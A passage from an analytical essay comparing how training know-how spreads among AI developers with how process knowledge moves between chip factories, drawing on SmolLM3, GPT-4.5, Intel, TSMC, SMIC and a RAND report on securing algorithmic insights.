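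The team relaunched, and for two days nothing seemed wrong. But after about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, despite being nearly twice as large and having better data. Its loss was falling steadily, so the team might have missed the problem without SmolLM2's saved checkpoints for comparison.

The team had already tested nearly every other difference between the two models, which left the way it split each layer across two GPUs. A model's weights start as random numbers, and both GPUs were using the same seed to generate them, so the two halves of each layer began with related weights instead of independent ones. The ablations on 3-billion-parameter models had contained the same bug, but the researchers had compared those models only with one another, and the results looked reasonable. They confirmed the cause by training a smaller model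 with and without the split. The fix took a few lines of code, and they made it within a day of noticing the gap. Then they restarted the run from the beginning.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was a much larger project. In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded a discussion of its pretraining with Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency and algorithms.

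OpenAI began the GPT-4.5 project about two years before the release, when it knew that a large new cluster of chips was coming. A year before the main run, the team started a series of large "de-risking" runs. According to *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), the team began with GPT-4's known configuration, added new features one by one, and checked that each still helped as the runs grew. Six to nine months before the launch, the team ran a large test to check that the model's design and the computer systems worked well together.

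No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to train the model across several. Hamamoto describes the change in scale as going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. The whole system then fails about ten times as often, even though each part fails no more often than before, and problems once rare enough to ignore can become catastrophic. OpenAI also saw failure patterns that the hardware's makers had never seen.

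"We almost always go into a launch with a lot of unresolved issues," a member of the GPT-4.5 team said, in a transcript quoted by Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. Failures were frequent early in the run because the hardware was new, and became much rarer as the engineers came to understand it. This is probably the closest thing in AI to a fab's rising yield, since the engineers learned about physical equipment by using it.

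The hardest bug to find produced several errors that seemed unrelated. Crashes came only once every hundred or thousand steps, and a passage quoted by Lockwood makes clear that the team could easily have dismissed them. When the engineers voted on the likeliest cause, the fewest votes went to the correct answer, torch.sum, the PyTorch function that adds up numbers. The team had first suspected the more specialised code that OpenAI used for most of its heavy calculations. With certain data, torch.sum ran code that most users never trigger and accessed the wrong part of memory. An engineer found the mistake by reading through the code, and a single fix resolved all the errors.

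As the team solved such problems, the run sped up, and the estimated time to completion fell from two years to "something tangible". Some changes the team made during the run helped more than it expected.

Much of this work depended on judgement. Staff spent a lot of time watching loss curves, and one of them compared interpreting the noisy signals to reading tea leaves. Signs that looked very bad turned out to be harmless about half the time. OpenAI had good records, but it still needed people who could tell the harmless signs from the real problems. Chen told Kantrowitz that stopping a run, analysing it and restarting was normal for OpenAI's large models, including GPT-4 and its reasoning models.

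### Repeating an old run

GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Paino estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. His estimate had some support from GPT-4o, a model of roughly GPT-4's ability, which OpenAI had trained with far fewer people, using much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research programme. Selsam added that a task becomes much easier once you know someone else has done it.

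The estimate covers staff, not compute. It also assumes people who have OpenAI's code, tools and past results, so it gives little indication of how many people an outsider would need. But Hugging Face, which has no access to OpenAI's secrets, thinks two or three people with enough compute could pretrain a model like Llama 3. Later stages have also become easier to repeat. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher reproduced the main steps of post-training, including reinforcement learning, on a single machine in weeks, mainly by following a recipe like SmolLM3's. That is far below frontier scale, but it shows how much of the method people can now learn from published work.

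If these estimates are roughly right, experience carries over strongly from one AI generation to the next. The work on GPT-4.5 made a model of GPT-4's class much easier to train. It is less clear how much that work helped with the next, larger model, which matters more for keeping a lead. Tootoonchian said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what OpenAI's existing system could handle, and that another tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance.

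### Experiments as trial wafers

Developers spend far more searching for a recipe than on the runs that produce their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
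|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the compute each model used, the price of renting chips and how efficiently the developers used them. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Some of the remaining money paid for generating training data and for models that the companies never released, rather than for experiments. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably smaller than their share of the cost.

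Even so, final runs would remain a minority of spending under any plausible correction. A follower that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu does not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

SmolLM3's compute was divided very differently. Its main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, while ablations, debugging and the restart took 161,280, so the main run was 63 percent of the total. The comparison is inexact because these figures cover the pretraining of one model and leave out the company's other research. But Hugging Face also had a tested recipe from SmolLM2 and was not trying to reach the frontier. Experiments probably take up a larger share of the budget when a developer has to discover what nobody has published.

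These experiments serve some of the same purposes as trial wafers. They show which changes help, and they use time and equipment that a follower would also need. But a fab can sell the good chips from the wafers it learns on, so early customers pay for some of its learning, while a small test model usually earns nothing. In this respect, AI experiments are more like process development than the long improvement in yield that follows.

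A fab can also compare thousands of nearly identical wafers from its full-scale process and look for patterns in the failures. A developer may have only one run at the largest size, and if the result is poor, it can't easily tell whether the cause was chance or the training recipe. It has to break the problem into smaller tests, as Hugging Face did when it trained a smaller model with and without the split.

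### Fixes that copy and faults that are new

Developers can copy software fixes perfectly. Once Hugging Face had corrected the random seeds, every later run with that code had the correction. PyTorch is open source, so a fix to torch.sum can reach every developer that updates the library, including those that never saw the crash. In a fab, by contrast, engineers have to correct each machine that drifts out of calibration, and it may drift again.

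Records of training runs are easy to share as well. In its *SmolLM3* announcement, Hugging Face gave the exact settings and data proportions and promised to release training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 did much the same for Olmo 3. With these checkpoints, another team can compare its model with SmolLM3 at the same stage of training. Hugging Face discovered its seed bug through this kind of comparison. A frontier developer's private logs could be just as useful to a rival that obtained them.

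But fixing old bugs does not stop new ones from appearing. SmolLM3's first slowdowns came partly from a program that the team had adopted since its previous model. The risk grows when a developer combines many improvements, since each may contain an error too small to notice alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh stresses in his notes that developers need a disciplined process for combining them. Part of such a process is written down as tests and rules, but it also depends on whether people follow the rules when a deadline is close.

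The leader also meets the faults of each new scale first and may have to solve them without help. Solving them gives it an advantage only as long as the solutions stay private. In the GPT-4.5 discussion, Tootoonchian wished for a network that would work around its own faults without involving the training software. OpenAI has since described a network design for its largest clusters that addresses this problem. Previously, one failed link could crash a whole training job. OpenAI staff explain in the OpenAI Podcast's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* that the company is making the design open source. A follower that later builds a cluster of that size can therefore start with a solution that OpenAI had to develop itself.

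## How process knowledge moves between chip factories

A chipmaker that wants to run an existing process in a second factory can send every recipe and specification it has written down. It usually sends engineers too, sometimes hundreds, because documents alone are seldom enough. Companies that lack a leading chipmaker's process have likewise tried to hire the people who run it.

### Learning to build a laser

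The best-known study of this problem is about lasers. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got beyond about half that pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days, but newcomers found it much harder. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

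Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although plenty had been published and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve such links between laboratories, four of which involved someone moving for a long period. Scientists twice tried and failed to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

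Part of the reason was ordinary secrecy, which is not evidence of tacit knowledge. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered no other information.

The experts also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A visitor noticed its importance only because of his own earlier experience. Another laboratory handed out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be cut very precisely. One group found this impossible, but two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working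 laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

Collins admits that a new experimental field was an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge, and he does not rule out that a laboratory could build the laser from publications. Still, even specialists can take a long time to reproduce a result. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how little energy the crystal loses as it vibrates. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge.

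### Copying a whole factory

Intel had similar trouble moving processes between its own plants. Its six or so large plants nominally ran the same technology but used different machines and recipes. Barrett, who then ran Intel's manufacturing, said in the talk *Copy Exactly* (2009) that moving a product from one plant to another was "next to impossible". With the 1-micron process, each new factory had to repeat much the same learning. With the 0.8-micron process, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to match those of the original line. Hatch and Mowery found the same kind of loss when other companies moved processes between plants.

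From the 0.5-micron generation on, Intel used a method it named "Copy Exactly!" to transfer processes between factories. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They could make an exception only if copying was physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. European factories, for example, had to run on a different mains voltage.

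Intel required its factories to copy equipment and settings exactly because its engineers could no longer tell which details were safe to change. Air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water, which had once made little difference, now affected the results. In one case, even the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. When some engineers asked to use a different pump, with fewer bends in its pipe but the same pressure, Intel refused because two set-ups that match under ideal conditions may start to perform differently as the machines age or the surroundings change.

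The engineers then compared the two factories at four levels. They checked what went into each machine, such as gas flows and temperatures, and what came out of each step, such as the thickness of a film. Next they compared small test structures that took several steps to make, and finally the chips themselves. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting something else, because that might upset a property nobody was measuring.

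This made faults easier to find. When a subtle problem appeared in the metal wiring of one new factory, engineers had to check only the few places where it differed from the original. Within a week they found the cause, a typing error in a recipe. Intel reported that two new factories matched the original line's yields, and that all three then improved together because each adopted the others' fixes. These are the company's own results, but they are a large improvement on the year it had needed before.

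Copy Exactly! lets a company transfer knowledge that nobody has identified. If every hose is the same length, nobody needs to know whether the length matters. But the method depends on complete access to a working factory, and engineers from both sites also inspected each other's lines. A rival doesn't have that access and can't make those inspections. Intel also warned against using the method to develop new processes, because engineers need to be free to change things during development.

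An AI developer gets much the same benefit just by copying its training code, which includes any settings whose importance nobody understands.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC has recently made a much larger internal transfer. In May 2020 it announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix, Arizona, with production due to begin in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it had too few skilled workers to install the equipment.

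*为圆特朗普制造回流梦，赴美六年的台积电经历了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), is scornful of TSMC's US project but gives useful detail on the delays. Every step needed a permit, and even after approval the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, according to TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei. The company spent about $35 million on specialists who helped local authorities draft some 18,000 technical rules for chip factories. By the summer of 2023 about 12,000 construction workers were on site each day, but too few had experience fitting out such an advanced fab. TSMC tried to bring in about 500 technicians from Taiwan, but a local union objected that they would take American jobs. After months of talks, TSMC promised more local apprenticeships and accepted extra safety inspections.

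TSMC also sent hundreds of its new American employees, including engineers, to Taiwan to learn in working factories, often for a year or more.

In October 2023, with the plant behind schedule, the columnist John Naughton argued in the Guardian that its difficulties came down "to people and what they know". DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* quotes the column, which compared the plant to Collins's lasers. The comparison seems only partly right. Many of the delays came from permits and construction, before the factory could process any wafers, so they are weak evidence of how hard the chip process itself was to move. But fitting out a fab is also skilled work that people learn by doing, and the shortage of people who had done it was a shortage of know-how.

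Once the machines were in place, the transfer went well. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who headed TSMC's American business, said that early production in Arizona had yields about 4 percentage points higher than comparable plants in Taiwan. Volume production of N4, a 4nm-class process, began in the fourth quarter, and TSMC's annual report for 2024 described the yield as comparable to Taiwan's. Both statements come from the company, and neither gives the actual yields. TSMC had been making N4 chips in Taiwan since 2022, so engineers had already fixed many of the process's faults before it reached Arizona.

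TSMC's first Arizona fab was contributing to profits by July 2026, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products this year. TSMC finished the building for its second fab in 2025 and aims to start volume production of 3nm (N3) chips there in the second half of 2027. It broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026, as part of a plan that now totals $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

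N3 will reach Arizona almost five years after TSMC began making it in Taiwan, compared with a little over two years for N4. These delays mostly reflect when TSMC decided to build and equip each fab, rather than how long it takes to transfer know-how. TSMC has shown that it can reproduce its yields on another continent when it owns the process, can buy the machines and can send its own people.

### When the owner is willing to share

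TSMC began with foreign technology. In the 1970s Taiwan's government set up a public research organisation, which built a pilot plant with the American electronics company RCA. The organisation sent about 40 engineers to RCA for training. Goldberg and colleagues recount that the government later passed the organisation's technology to private companies through licences and spin-offs, including TSMC. The Dutch company Philips took 27.5 percent of the new firm and supplied technology and patent rights.

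South Korea and Japan also relied on foreign partners. In Korea, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai formed 22 technology alliances with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985, and each bought American firms for their engineers and technology. In Japan, a government ministry decided which companies could license foreign technology and guaranteed the payments. It forced changes in 40 percent of the agreements submitted, usually in favour of the Japanese side.

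These histories help support the finding that no country outside the United States built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Goldberg and colleagues think this dependence also explains why China remained behind after decades of similar policies. Japan, Korea and Taiwan were American allies, and American companies were willing to share technology with them. China had more trouble finding partners, and until the 2010s its chip market was too small for it to demand technology in return for access.

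The finding covers foreign technology in general, including patents, machines and product designs as well as training, so it can't show how much depended on know-how alone. It does show that the owner's willingness to share mattered. Japanese companies expected Korean companies to become competitors, so they shared much less with them than American companies did.

Chipmakers can sometimes learn what they need from a rival by visiting its factories. In the mid-1980s Japanese chipmakers were underselling Intel, and Barrett took planeloads of colleagues to tour their factories. After about two years, Intel's managers concluded that the Japanese were applying ordinary statistical control and well-designed experiments with more discipline than Intel did, and had no great secret. Intel trained its whole staff in these methods, and by 1990 Japanese executives were coming to see how Intel made chips.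 In this case the knowledge was already in textbooks, but Intel hadn't put it into practice.

### SMIC's two settlements

SMIC acquired much of its early know-how from TSMC without TSMC's consent. Richard Chang, a Texas Instruments veteran, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000, the same year TSMC bought his previous foundry. He recruited heavily in Taiwan.

TSMC sued SMIC in California in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had infringed its patents, hired more than 100 former TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring confidential documents. The companies settled in January 2005, before a verdict. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and the two companies licensed each other's patents until the end of 2010.

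In August 2006 TSMC sued again, accusing SMIC of breaking the agreement by continuing to use TSMC's trade secrets, including in newer processes. This time the case went to trial, and in November 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misappropriated the secrets. The companies settled within days, before the jury had set damages, and Chang resigned. SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC about 8 percent of its shares, with the right to buy roughly 2 percent more.

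SMIC was one of the four largest foundries by 2005, five years after its founding. Chinese foundries sold their first 90nm wafers at prices low enough to suggest that they had already learned from others, perhaps partly through hiring. The two settlements cost about $335 million in cash, because the second cancelled the last payments due under the first. This is about a sixth of the $2 billion that Goldberg and colleagues give as the cost of building a fab.

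But SMIC did not catch up. It began volume production at 14nm only in late 2019, more than four years after TSMC started production on its equivalent 16nm process. The recipes and people that SMIC obtained in the early 2000s helped it enter the industry, but it still had to develop each later process while TSMC moved ahead.

### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song's career shows how hiring can move process knowledge at a later stage. He worked at TSMC from 1992 to 2009 and became one of its senior research managers. He then taught at a South Korean university with close links to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011.

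TSMC sued Liang that year. According to an expert comparison it gave the court, Samsung's chips had become steadily more like TSMC's over several generations. Similar machines and the same physical limits could also lead two companies to similar designs, so the comparison could not settle what Liang had passed on. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a civil order that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets.

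Samsung began mass production of 14nm chips in early 2015, some months before TSMC's 16nm process reached volume production. Both processes used a new type of transistor, the FinFET, whose channel stands up like a fin.

Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017. SMIC was then struggling to make good 28nm chips, but two years later it was producing at 14nm. In December 2020 Liang offered to resign in a dispute over another appointment, though he ended up staying. In his resignation letter, which became public, he wrote that in about three years his team of some 2,000 engineers had developed every generation from 28nm to 7nm, work that would normally take ten years or more. He had an obvious interest in presenting his record well, but analysts who later took SMIC's chips apart found a 7nm process.

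### Theft cases since 2025

TSMC's more recent cases involve different kinds of knowledge, and only one of them has ended in a conviction.

In the completed case, the engineer Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip machinery. From August 2023, he asked former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops so that he could photograph the screens with his phone. Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-jie, opened files using passwords borrowed from colleagues who did not know what he was doing. The material included experimental results from the 2nm process. These details come from *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

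In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to between two and six years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine, according to Taipei Times (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected the two appeals on 30 July, making those sentences final. Tokyo Electron had earlier dismissed an employee over the case, but said its own investigation had not confirmed any leak of the information.

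The case shows that some of the most valuable knowledge about a new process is codified, since a phone camera was enough to copy it. It is not an example of a rival chipmaker learning to make 2nm chips, because the court found that Chen Li-ming wanted to help Tokyo Electron sell more machines to TSMC. A toolmaker could use the copied results because it already understood the machines.

The second case is still only an allegation. Lo Wei-jen spent 18 years at Intel before joining TSMC in 2004, where he rose to senior vice president and helped bring the 5nm, 3nm and 2nm processes into mass production. He retired from TSMC in 2025 and returned to Intel. TSMC sued him that November, alleging that he had taken confidential information. *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026) reports that by July 2026 prosecutors had searched his homes and asked to seize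 his shares and property, but it mentions no ruling against him. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has said he sees no merit in the allegations.

Even if Lo took no documents, he knows a great deal about how TSMC solved its problems. A court order to return files wouldn't erase his memory of which approaches failed. This is why TSMC's earlier suit against Liang asked the court to bar him from working for a competitor.

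Prosecutors brought a third case in July 2026 against a former deputy manager at TSMC. They accuse him of copying 21 documents for use at a materials-analysis company he planned to set up in China, and are seeking a seven-year sentence. TSMC itself discovered the copying and recovered the documents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026).

### How much hiring achieves by itself

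On one reading of these cases, know-how moves with people, and a company that is behind can narrow the gap by hiring the right ones. Liang's career fits this reading well, because both companies made unusually fast progress after he arrived. Collins's finding that laboratories learned from people who had built a working laser fits it too.

Neither Samsung's nor SMIC's progress can be credited to Liang alone, because companies tend to hire famous engineers when they are also spending heavily on everything else. Samsung had its own large research staff, had worked on processes with IBM and ran one of the world's biggest memory businesses. SMIC had strong support from the Chinese government.

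On the other reading, experienced people help only a company that also has the machines and enough production to learn from. SMIC's progress up to 7nm is consistent with this. Its first 7nm-class process, N+2, is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TSMC had developed N7 for DUV lithography, and SMIC had DUV machines, so knowing how TSMC did it was directly useful. TSMC used EUV machines for the following generations, and SMIC could not buy them. Liang wrote in his letter that work on the hardest parts of 5nm and 3nm had begun, but that full development had to wait for an EUV machine. SMIC has since improved its process without one, though it remains behind commercial 5nm technology.

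Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), a failed company in the Chinese city of Wuhan, is a more extreme example. In 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research at TSMC for years, as its chief executive. It promised 14nm and then 7nm chips. Chiang's experience was of little use because the company never finished its factory. The money ran out, the local government took over in 2020, and the company dismissed its staff without having produced a chip.

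The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth, at least for equipment. Hiring probably saved SMIC years of trial and error on processes its machines could run, but much less on those they couldn't. The importance of production volume is harder to judge because Samsung and SMIC already had machines and customers when Liang arrived.

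## Training methods, trade secrets and researchers who change employers

An engineer who leaves a leading chipmaker may be of little use to a rival that lacks the right machines, whereas an AI researcher who changes employers may know a trick that new colleagues can code that afternoon and test by the end of the week. Some AI know-how is harder to transfer, so how long a leader stays ahead depends partly on which kinds of know-how give it its lead.

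*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, sets out what makes algorithmic insights easy or hard to steal. It defines these as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, but not weights or raw data. An insight is harder to protect if it is small, if many employees need it for their work, or if outsiders can infer it from the finished model. Its value to a rival depends on whether it also works on other models and on how soon everyone else will discover it.

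A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but a training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it. A rival could therefore get the recipe by breaking into a computer, copying a document or getting one of the developers to talk.

### Five kinds of know-how

AI know-how falls roughly into five kinds, listed here from the easiest to copy to the hardest.

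| Kind of know-how | How a rival can get it | What the rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Read the paper | Check that the method helps its own model |
| Short unpublished tricks | Hear about them in one conversation | Write a few lines of code and run the same check |
| Long recipes with interacting settings | Copy the code and the notes | Adapt them to its own chips, data and software |
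| Data and reinforcement-learning environments | Copy the files, or buy or build equivalents | Keep adding harder material as models improve |
| Judgement about which ideas will scale | Hire the people who have it | Give them enough compute to use it |

Published methods make up a large part of any training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give examples that include the Transformer, the Adam algorithm for adjusting weights, and LoRA, a way to adapt a finished model that takes little compute, all of which are described in public papers. They could hardly have listed secret methods, so their examples don't show how much remains unpublished.

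Long recipes are hard to copy in part because the best value for one setting often depends on the others. Suppose a recipe has 30 settings with three possible values each. If the settings didn't affect one another, a developer could start from any combination and find the best one with 60 tests, two for each setting. If every setting affected every other, the developer would have about 200 trillion combinations to consider. Real recipes are somewhere in between. A copy of the code gives a new employer all 30 settings. A researcher who remembers 20 of them still saves the employer a great deal of work, but the remaining ten allow 59,049 combinations.

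A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of tasks for a model to practise on, with a way to grade each attempt. For example, the model might have to repair a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. Environments and datasets are files, so a thief can copy them perfectly, but nobody can memorise them. A follower that doesn't steal them must buy them or build its own. Environments also become less useful as models improve, because a model learns little from a task it already solves every time.

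Judgement is the closest of the five to a fab engineer's know-how. Someone has to decide which small experiments to trust before the company commits months of compute. A company can record which ideas it tried and what happened, but it is harder to record why an experienced researcher thought a disappointing result deserved a second test.

### Costly to find, easy to carry

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he was worried about industrial espionage, particularly by China. He said of the industry's algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the think tank's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

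Amodei gave no example, and he was asking the US government for help with security, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But his claim is plausible if finding an idea that works accounts for most of its cost. If a developer tests 200 ideas at $500,000 each and only one works, finding that idea has cost $100 million. A rival that hears of it can test it for $500,000 or use it without testing.

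Training tricks and fab know-how are both hard to discover, but fab know-how usually remains hard to use, as Intel found when it moved processes between its own plants. A training trick can be a few lines of code that do the same thing on anyone's computers, although they may help one model more than another. A phone camera was enough to copy some of TSMC's 2nm results, so the contrast isn't absolute, but any developer with enough chips can use a training trick.

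The rate of progress gives a rough idea of how much time such a secret is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a secret divides the compute a developer needs by k, it is worth

T = 8 × log₂(k) months

of average progress. A trick that cuts compute by 20 percent (k = 1.25) is worth about two and a half months, and one that halves it is worth eight. Amodei thinks costs fall faster, by about four times a year, which would make the second trick worth only six months. These values apply on the day of the discovery, and they shrink as rivals find the same trick or a better one.

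Although a thief can run stolen model weights immediately, stealing a training method is in some ways better because the thief can use it in every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences between answers. A rival that had obtained the method before its publication would have had no new model to use, but could have made all its later models more helpful. It would also have needed its own compute, data and capable engineers, and a thief without these might do better to sell the secret.

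### What it would take to keep a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for insights, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000. Level 2 should stop professional hackers who attack opportunistically, and level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state agencies. Level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations, on which they might spend up to $1 billion and employ 1,000 people for years.

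The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, the company divides its secrets into formal compartments and monitors what passes between them. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and staff accept limits on foreign travel and social media. At level 5, staff work in isolated, shielded buildings, possibly with living quarters on site, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

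These levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, whom RAND consulted at and after a workshop in May 2025, not on tests of real companies. The experts worried most about people. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, and they saw casual conversations and conference talks as major risks. They strongly agreed that companies should divide up their secrets but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile.

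Secrecy can slow a company's own research. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, such as how a training method behaves with different data. At level 5, a data specialist with that question would have to send it through an administrator and wait for a written summary with the sensitive details removed. A leading company under these restrictions might learn more slowly and lose some of its lead.

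### How quickly others have matched a breakthrough

Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months with only a rough description of its design. They knew that a single trained system went from data on related proteins to a finished structure, but not the exact architecture, how DeepMind had scored errors during training, or its other training innovations. DeepMind published those details in July 2021, on the same day that the academics' version, RoseTTAFold, appeared.

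Epoch AI compared the two programs' average TM-scores, which measure how closely a predicted structure matches the real one. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, and AlphaFold 2 about 3 × 10²¹. The outline was therefore enough to come within ten points of AlphaFold 2 with about half the compute. That gap is a rough upper limit on how much the unpublished details improved the score, because the smaller training run could account for some of it.

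Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reimplemented the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement, though this is hearsay. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make both lags longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. They contrast it with a subtle training trick, which may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

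Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1 and that OpenAI used ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵, to train o1. The o1 figure is speculative. It is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. If so, most of the difference is between the base models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and the comparison is little help in estimating how much compute either company used to teach its model to reason. R1 also came close to o1 on only some tests.

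The estimate covers training runs but not the work of learning how to do them. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final run for V3 and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Amodei argued at CFR that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the industry's trend of falling costs. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company could match the engineering innovations of the American leaders.

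### Why it helps to know that something works

A rival can learn a lot from a breakthrough even if the inventor explains nothing, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. In 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy ran a faster one less than seven weeks later. Similarly, once one AI developer achieves something, others realise that they can too and put much more effort into it.

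Part of the effect comes from a change in the estimated odds of success. Suppose an approach would be worth $200 million to a company if it worked, and trying it properly would cost $50 million. If the company puts its chance of success at 10 percent, the expected payoff is $20 million and the attempt isn't worth making. After a competitor succeeds, the company might raise its estimate to 90 percent. The expected payoff is then $180 million, and the company should start at once, even though it has learned nothing else about the method.

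A failed experiment is a reason to drop an idea that nobody has made work. But if researchers hear that someone has made it work, they can assume the fault is in their own version and keep looking for it.

Knowing that a result is possible isn't always enough to reproduce it, as Western laboratories found when they tried to repeat the Russian measurements of sapphire. AI developers are better placed because they already share most of their tools and methods and can test a guess in days. Knowing that a result is possible should therefore help them most with an idea like reasoning, where an announcement reveals the general approach and many teams have the means to try it. It should help less when success depends on hundreds of small choices.

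### Hiring researchers

Competitors can learn from an announcement that an idea works, but a researcher who helped develop it may also know which versions failed. Leading developers pay researchers well for this knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living.

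Meta ran the most expensive recruiting campaign. In June 2025, after a poor reception for its Llama 4 models, it paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

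If Altman's figure is right, the bonuses were as large as the value of the secret in Amodei's example. Meta may still have wanted the researchers for what they would discover next, rather than for secrets they already knew. In April 2026, before Meta's next generation of models came out, Epoch AI treated the results of the hiring as an open question.

Meta is a useful case because it was already one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips and had years of experience with large training runs when it hired researchers from other companies. SMIC, by contrast, was still limited by its machines after it hired Liang Mong-song. If Meta had mainly lacked knowledge that the new researchers could bring, it should have improved quickly after hiring them. But even a large improvement would be hard to credit to them alone, because Meta was also buying more chips and reorganising its research.

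### Trade-secret lawsuits

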